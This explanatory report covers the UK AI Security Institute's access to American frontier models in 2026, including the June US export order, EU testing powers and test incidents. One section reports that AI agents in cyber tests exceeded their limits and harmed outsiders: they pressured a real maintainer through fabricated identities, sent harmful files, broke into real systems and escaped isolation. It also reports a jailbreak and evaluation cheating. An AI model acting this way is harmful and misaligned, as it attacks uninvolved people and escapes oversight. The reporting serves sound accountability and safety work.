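Security experts widely cited the British findings. Most of them couldn't try the model themselves, so the report was the only independent evidence they had. This made it more valuable than the Sonnet and o1 reports, which covered models that anyone could already use when the reports were published. The British report also gave ministers and security agencies in Britain early notice of a hacking tool that other countries might soon be able to build.

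UK AISI still received no information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore also had institutes by then, but Anthropic didn't give them the model. This was Anthropic's own choice, and five months later it also withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI.

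## The US export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Until then British testers had needed only a developer's consent to test an American model. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first time the US is known to have used export law to restrict a particular advanced AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

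### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block hacking and other dangerous work. Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted. Anyone who got around Fable 5's safeguards could therefore get some of the abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected users.

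The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and no passage quoted in the press makes an exception for allied governments.

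The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026), so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not say what those services might do with the models.

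*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fuller public case made by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export law only when Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

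Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release anything. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

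It is hard to say who was right about the jailbreak, since one account comes from a former official and the other from the company that was losing business. The government's general worry was reasonable, because Anthropic itself had kept the first Mythos model from the public over its hacking ability. A security researcher told his followers that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

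The order was still a strange remedy. The government had helped test Fable and, according to a person close to Anthropic, had approved its release three days earlier. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

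Some critics thought the government was punishing Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and the public evidence is consistent with either explanation.

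### How the government withdrew the order

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and negotiations continued in private. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a second letter that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained blocked.

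A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and customers began to regain access to Fable the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

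In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee. He denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it and said the government had assessed the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, UK AISI's closest partner in Washington. If CAISI did supply the assessment, it helped justify an order that covered UK AISI, whose testers had worked alongside the Americans in 2024.

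Kessler also said developers now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He meant companies that ignored a 2 June executive order, which set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. After the Anthropic order, Washington could back an informal request with a credible threat. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, without any known export order.

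### What the law treats as an export

Commerce used the Export Administration Regulations, the rules for civilian goods and technology that could also have military uses. They cover several kinds of transfer. If Anthropic sent a controlled file from San Francisco to London, that would be an export. If the London recipient sent it on to Paris, that would be a re-export. If the recipient instead passed it to another organisation in Britain, that would be an in-country transfer.

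The fourth kind, a deemed export, happens without anything leaving the United States. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, quotes the rule, which covers any release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled source code to a British engineer in California counts as exporting it to Britain.

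Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS can bypass its published lists by sending a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular transfer. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One lets Commerce send "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for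 worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the steps required before the government can identify an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't need sign-off from other departments. That defends the use of those letters but leaves open whether Commerce met the requirements for identifying an emerging technology.

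### Whether using a model on a server is an export

Rozenshtein points out that Commerce could mean three things by "exporting" a model: handing over its weights, handing over its answers, or letting someone use it.

The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. They stay on servers that Anthropic controls and ordinary users never receive them, so a rule about weights would mainly affect the company's foreign engineers.

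Some of a model's replies might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether a reply needed a licence would then depend on what it said. This would be a weak basis for banning every foreigner from asking the model anything, unless the government could show that Anthropic's safeguards didn't reliably stop the dangerous replies.

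The letter seems to have relied on the broadest idea, that access to the model is itself an export. This contradicted Commerce's own advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

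The Harvard Law Review essay also compares chatbots with ordinary software. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with much effort. A chatbot user receives even less, only the replies.

Commerce's best answer is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on its replies. This can transfer some of the model's abilities without copying its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a hosted model's capability crosses the border, and that this capability is also the government's concern.

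Under the law as it stood in June, Commerce had the weaker case. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and as far as is known, no court has decided that question. Foreign evaluators therefore can't assume that testing over a network is safe from export law.

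### An invented example

Suppose three people work for an American non-profit in San Francisco. Dana is a US citizen, Luis is a Mexican citizen with permanent residency, and Priya is a British citizen on a work visa. In mid-June they test Mythos 5 over the internet and email their results to a partner organisation in London. Suppose also that Anthropic had found a way to keep the model running for Americans, although in reality nobody outside the company could have run this test until 26 June.

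| Act | Under the letter of 12 June | Under Commerce's earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Dana or Luis uses the model | No licence | No licence |
| Priya uses the model | Licence, because it is a deemed export to Britain | No licence for access alone |
| A colleague in London logs in | Licence, because it is an export | No licence for access alone |
| Any of the three emails London the scores, such as "solved 14 of 40 tasks" | No licence | No licence |
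| Any of the three emails London a reply with controlled technical details | The letter probably doesn't apply, but ordinary export rules do | Depends on the details and the rules for Britain |
| Priya reads that reply in San Francisco | Same as emailing it | Same as emailing it |

Luis can take part because a permanent resident is not a "foreign person", the legal term the letter used. Anthropic and most newspapers described the order as a ban on "foreign nationals", a broader term that seems to include him.

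Anthropic would have to get the licence for Priya's access, because the letter was addressed to Anthropic. But the non-profit would be responsible for what it emailed to London, even if Dana sent the emails, because the exporter is normally whoever decides to send controlled information abroad.

Suppose instead that the three work in UK AISI's San Francisco office. An American non-profit could have carried on by leaving the testing to Dana and Luis, but UK AISI probably couldn't have, because it is part of the British government and the legal definition of a foreign person includes foreign organisations. Anthropic would probably have needed a licence to give the institute access even if all its staff were American.

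### Whether the order stopped UK AISI's work

UK AISI had already finished its most useful work on Fable. In the weeks before the launch, it attacked the model's safeguards alongside the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says they spent thousands of hours on this together.

No public source shows whether the order interrupted UK AISI's work. The order's terms covered the institute, and Anthropic said it was removing access "for all users". But it isn't known whether the institute was testing either model on 12 June, whether it had a separate connection that stayed open, or whether Anthropic applied for a licence on its behalf. The exemption of 26 June probably didn't help the institute, because Anthropic described the partners it covered as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and UK AISI is neither American nor an infrastructure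 operator.

Any interruption was over by about the end of July, when the institute was testing Mythos 5 (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Even 18 days is a long time in AI evaluation, because a whole pre-release test can take less time.

The timing would also have been bad, because the government had banned foreigners over a suspected jailbreak, and UK AISI is unusually good at finding and checking jailbreaks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models improve if they are to help developers find such flaws. Rozenshtein similarly argues that Anthropic might have needed some of its foreign employees to fix the problem that worried the government.

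### When the test itself releases controlled information

Some legal risk remained after the order was withdrawn. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that access to a powerful model can raise export problems even when the model itself is not export-controlled. The part reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire gives the example of a pre-release test of whether a model can help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a test could release controlled information to whoever runs it.

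Testing is more likely to break export law when the model is more dangerous, because the test is designed to elicit dangerous information. The tester removes the safeguards and asks for it. If the model gives a detailed, correct answer that nobody has published, the answer may count as controlled technology. If it does, and the tester is a foreigner in San Francisco, she has received a deemed export.

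An earlier article by the same two authors, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, gives some evidence. They and a specialist in the separate rules on military technology asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of weapons and defence equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, without any jailbreak. The test was only a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check that the answers worked, and the authors did not publish the categories.

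They think that the developer, not the user, is usually the exporter of a model's answers, because the developer decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable for a breach it didn't intend. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to turn away a foreign tester even when no official has asked them to. The harmless stand-ins that UK AISI uses for secret material reduce the risk but can't eliminate it, because a tester doesn't control what the model outputs.

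Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish a clear framework for vetting foreigners, based on the risk of what each person would see. They don't conclude that companies should exclude foreigners. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic order had already directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. In their earlier article, Khawam and Schnabel also recommended technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, a company screens its staff, restricts and logs their use of sensitive systems, trains them in export law and audits the results.

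Vetting would be far less damaging than a blanket ban. The Information reported that administration officials had considered such a ban, which would have barred foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped it from the June executive order after the industry objected. An overly strict rule can also defeat its own purpose. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger from them.

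The proposal is about employees of American companies, and it would suit some foreign evaluators better than others. Priya could pass a background check and go back to work at her American non-profit, but UK AISI's testers could pass the same check and still face the objection that they report to the British government. Vetting establishes whether a person is trustworthy, while a foreign government would also need permission to receive what its staff learn. Vetting would also let the United States reject individual testers, much as Iran can reject individual nuclear inspectors.

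### The allies' complaint

The European Commission objected within two days. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He called the risks a shared challenge and said the episode showed why Europe needed more technology of its own.

The order was arguably too broad. The stated danger was military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement treated a British government tester the same way as a Russian one. Ball noted on the day of the order that the administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while banning Britain from America's best models. The US government would reply that a jailbreak can spread quickly, and that Anthropic couldn't tell a user in London from a Russian agent pretending to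 be there. That is a fair argument about Fable's millions of anonymous customers, but a much weaker one about UK AISI, whose identity was never in doubt.

For the first two weeks the discrimination had little practical effect, because Anthropic had shut out Americans as well. That changed on 26 June, when selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 and allied governments did not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

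European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with Mythos, and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A paper from the University of Surrey recommended guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. The June order is a reason to prefer government guarantees, because a contract with Anthropic could not have stopped the Commerce Department from requiring a licence.

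An intergovernmental guarantee would also have to deal with the executive order of 2 June. RUSI points out that the order gives the US government access to the most powerful models before any other country or organisation, and uses a classified threshold to decide which models qualify. Washington could therefore have developers give British testers access only after the US government, without banning anyone, and in September it asked them to do so.

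## Tests that harmed outsiders, spring to October 2026

An evaluator can also lose trust through its own mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took action against real people on the open internet. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems from a test environment set up by Irregular, an outside evaluator.

### UK AISI's runs of 25–28 July

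The British test was a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected file. UK AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included at least one of these actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online.

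In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, so the agents had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

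UK AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. Two of its own findings had given it good reason to reconsider sooner. In April, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

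Nobody was monitoring the July runs with purpose-built tools. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The behaviour had started on 25 July.

Some of the fault lay with Mythos 5 itself. In follow-up experiments published on 23 October, UK AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

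Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If so, Anthropic was monitoring its agents more closely than the outside tester it had trusted with an unfiltered model did. But Anthropic's record was no better that summer, because it found the three breaches in Irregular's environment only when it searched old test runs.

### The pause and the changes of 1 October

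UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has made all three: it tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Britain's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, supported the work. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned after the summer's incidents that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough.

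After a pause of about two months, the institute could then resume "most" of its evaluation activity, so some work apparently stayed on hold. UK AISI had continued some cyber work during the pause. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

In August the institute also said it planned to have METR, the American nonprofit, review the incident independently. An American reviewer would probably carry more weight in Washington than a British one. But UK AISI is one of METR's donors, so METR is not an ideal judge.

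Set-up errors continued after the new safeguards were introduced. In December UK AISI published a test of OpenAI models on a simulated company network, again with the models' safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. This time the known consequence was a less reliable result, and there were no reports of contact with outsiders.

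### Irregular's faulty test environment

UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, but Irregular's clients were relying on an environment that was supposed to be closed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes Irregular as an Israeli startup and names it as the tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which would make it a foreign-run evaluator for all three American companies.

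Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 cyber test runs. In one breach, a model published a harmful software package that outside machines downloaded and ran. Two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

In OpenAI's case, the model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Irregular paused the evaluations and notified those affected. According to a summary by the software company Hexnode, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data by the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, but was still checking.

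Kumari identifies the Meta model as Muse Spark. The Indian Express also lists Google among the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, but ITPro does not include Google among those affected by Irregular's tests.

Irregular later said its clients' disclosures all traced back to one fault in one test scenario. This makes the company look less careless than a series of separate failures would, but it also means one mistake by a shared evaluator can affect several developers at once.

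| Incident | Who ran the test | How agents reached outsiders | Whose set-up was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on a software maintainer | UK AISI | Deliberate internet access | UK AISI's |
| Three breaches by Anthropic models | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake | Irregular's |
| Break-in at a real website by an OpenAI model | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake | Irregular's |
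| Meta's incident | Irregular | The same fault, by Irregular's account | Irregular's |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Escape from an isolated environment | OpenAI's |

Developers share some responsibility for the outside tests. Anthropic called its incidents a "failure of operational security", though it attributed them to errors in the third-party environment. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access, according to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. This suggests that a developer can refuse such requests.

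Developers' own agents also caused a lot of trouble. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents (Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Unlike OpenAI, which cannot lose access to its own models, an outside evaluator can lose access after a single incident.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more accidents of this kind in October. Agents from an outside evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach private data.

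### Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests

Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models by the time it disclosed the breaches on 30 July. The pause lasted "several weeks", according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, and Anthropic also briefly stopped its internal tests. It announced on 31 August that outside testing had resumed. The company did not describe the pause as limited to Irregular, so an evaluator with a clean record could apparently lose several weeks of access because of a competitor's error.

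Anthropic also set conditions for outside organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards. These organisations must keep the model in an isolated system with no internet access by default, check the system's security before the test, and monitor the model throughout (Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*). ITPro adds that they must find out whether their tasks are impossible. UK AISI's July runs would have broken at least the rules on internet access and monitoring.

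The conditions are reasonable, but they have drawbacks. UK AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. A small evaluator may struggle to pay for constant monitoring. The conditions also give a developer a respectable reason to turn away a tester, and the tester may find that reason hard to contest if the developer alone decides what counts as secure.

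### Who answers for harm across a border

When a foreign evaluator's test harms a stranger's computer, the harm can become a dispute between states, because the victim may live in the country whose permission the evaluator needs. UK AISI did not say in its post where the software maintainer lives, but the agents worked through GitHub, an American platform, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. UK AISI told GitHub about the agents' actions before publishing the post, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

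The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. A tester who believed her agent was inside a simulation probably lacked that intent. She would have a weaker defence if she saw the agent attacking a real system and let it continue.

A claim for damages can be easier to bring, because negligence requires no intent. The victim would have to show that the tester failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. UK AISI's list of what it should have done differently could help such a claimant, which gives evaluators a reason to disclose less. After the summer's disclosures, evaluators would also find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the danger.

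UK AISI has one protection that a private company like Irregular lacks: American law generally shields foreign states from lawsuits, with an exception for some injuries inside the United States. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed an American's suit accusing Ethiopia of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the alleged wrongdoing had taken place abroad. By the same reasoning, an American harmed by an agent that testers launched from London might be unable to sue the British government. Its immunity would be less clear if they launched the agent from the institute's San Francisco office.

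Legal immunity does not protect a team from political blame and may increase that blame. Indonesian politicians asked why NAMRU-2's medical researchers needed protection from prosecution, and members of Congress could ask the same about British testers. If one of UK AISI's agents had damaged an American hospital, Congress would also want to know why a foreign government was running American models with their filters off. No prosecution or damages claim against UK AISI or Irregular over these incidents is publicly known.

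Contracts could settle in advance who pays, but the SC Media commentary argues that testing contracts have a more basic gap. They are written for a single engagement and assume that the test environment works as both sides expect. If the evaluator discovers a fault three months later, it may not be able to tell a client whether the fault affected that client's tests. The evaluator would need a record of which version and configuration it used in each run and who approved them. This record would also help a court or government decide whether the developer or the evaluator was at fault.

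Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the government's testers, telling The Indian Express that finding and sharing new behaviour like this was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". The incident supports his defence in that it produced evidence about Mythos 5 that a tamer test might have missed, but the defence is less persuasive to an outsider whom the agents targeted. In October Narayan announced amendments to a British cyber security bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

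### Whether the incidents led to the American request

In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. No known source connects that request to these incidents, though the timing suggests a possible link, since UK AISI's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold that month. A senior American official gave a different reason, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

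The White House had also begun tightening its control over model testing before July. In June it told CAISI, the US testing centre, to stop publishing assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. British mistakes cannot explain that decision.

The incidents could more plausibly have influenced Anthropic's own decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, the day after it announced the end of its pause on outside cyber tests. NDTV Profit reports that the company gave the institute no explanation. But Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, including those not involved in the July incidents.

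## The EU's legal power to evaluate models, from August 2026

British testers have always needed an invitation from the developer. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a developer to open a model for testing and fine it for refusing, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The power comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. By early December the Commission was not publicly known to have used this power. An EU agency got access to one of Anthropic's Mythos models through negotiation instead.

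### When the Commission may test a model

The power covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks, if the developer offers them in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, runs the evaluations after consulting a board of member states.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a developer is obeying the Act, but only if the developer's written answers are insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risks at Union level" from the most capable models, without waiting for written answers. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent AI experts can prompt such an investigation. The panel can issue an alert by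 simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

It is less clear whether the Commission can test a model before its launch. Stan writes that it can. But the Act exempts research and testing, and lawyers cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) argue that this puts a developer's own tests out of the Commission's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, also see a gap. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the EU can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Even if he is right, the Commission could step in only after such a loss of control. UK AISI has no legal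 power, but it has tested several models before their launch.

### What access a developer must give

Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". Under the detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may also ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. British officials asked for weights in 2023 and gave up when the companies refused, but the EU could order companies to provide them. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could object to handing over its weights if an interface would be enough.

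The Commission has to give its reasons and set a deadline. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers typed. As with the British tests, the Commission would have trouble checking that the developer had done so if the model ran on the developer's servers.

The maximum fine for refusing access is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

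The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

### Who may test for the Commission

The AI Office will probably need outside help. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, it had about 140 staff in mid-2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Benifei thinks that is nowhere near enough. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

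The European Commission can find outside experts through a public call for applicants, appoint them directly from the scientific panel, or hire them under its ordinary procurement rules. Before appointing anyone, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. The developer under evaluation can object to an expert but has no veto.

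These rules contain no test of nationality, foreign ownership or location. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long worked at Cambridge University, outside the EU, and METR has a paid contract with the AI Office even though it is American. Two other conditions could still keep foreign evaluators out:

- **Contracts with developers.** The most experienced evaluators usually have access agreements with the companies whose models they test. Such an agreement is not an automatic bar, but the Commission has to weigh it.
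- **Professional secrecy.** Experts must keep what they learn confidential under EU law. UK AISI reports to British ministers, so it would struggle to accept an appointment on those terms.

The Commission also buys technical help through tenders. In 2025 it advertised about €9 million of contracts for AI safety work, including testing models for hacking, loss of control, and help with chemical or biological weapons. EU tenders are normally open to bidders from the EU and from countries whose procurement agreements with it cover the work, but EU financial rules let the Commission restrict a security-sensitive contract to bidders that no foreign country controls. The Commission could therefore exclude an American or British team on much the same grounds that the US government uses against foreigners.

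### What the industry code adds

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it doesn't clearly require them to use outside evaluators. Companies promise to do so by signing the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

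Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched properly and found nobody suitable. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself. Her description seems to go somewhat further than the Act's wording.

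Under the code, evaluators need skill, independence and good security, but the developer chooses them. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise to the EU even if it hired only American evaluators. The code creates demand for outside testing but doesn't give any particular foreign team a right to do it.

The AI Office has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to seek experts' advice on a deeper arrangement, embedded evaluations of the most capable models.

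### How the EU got access to Mythos 5

OpenAI gave the EU access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. Anthropic took longer, offering ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in late May.

The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much of the EU's own systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model (Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*). The deal also needed US approval. StartupCafe, relaying a CNBC report, writes that the US government had at first opposed sharing Mythos with any foreign government, to keep America's technological lead.

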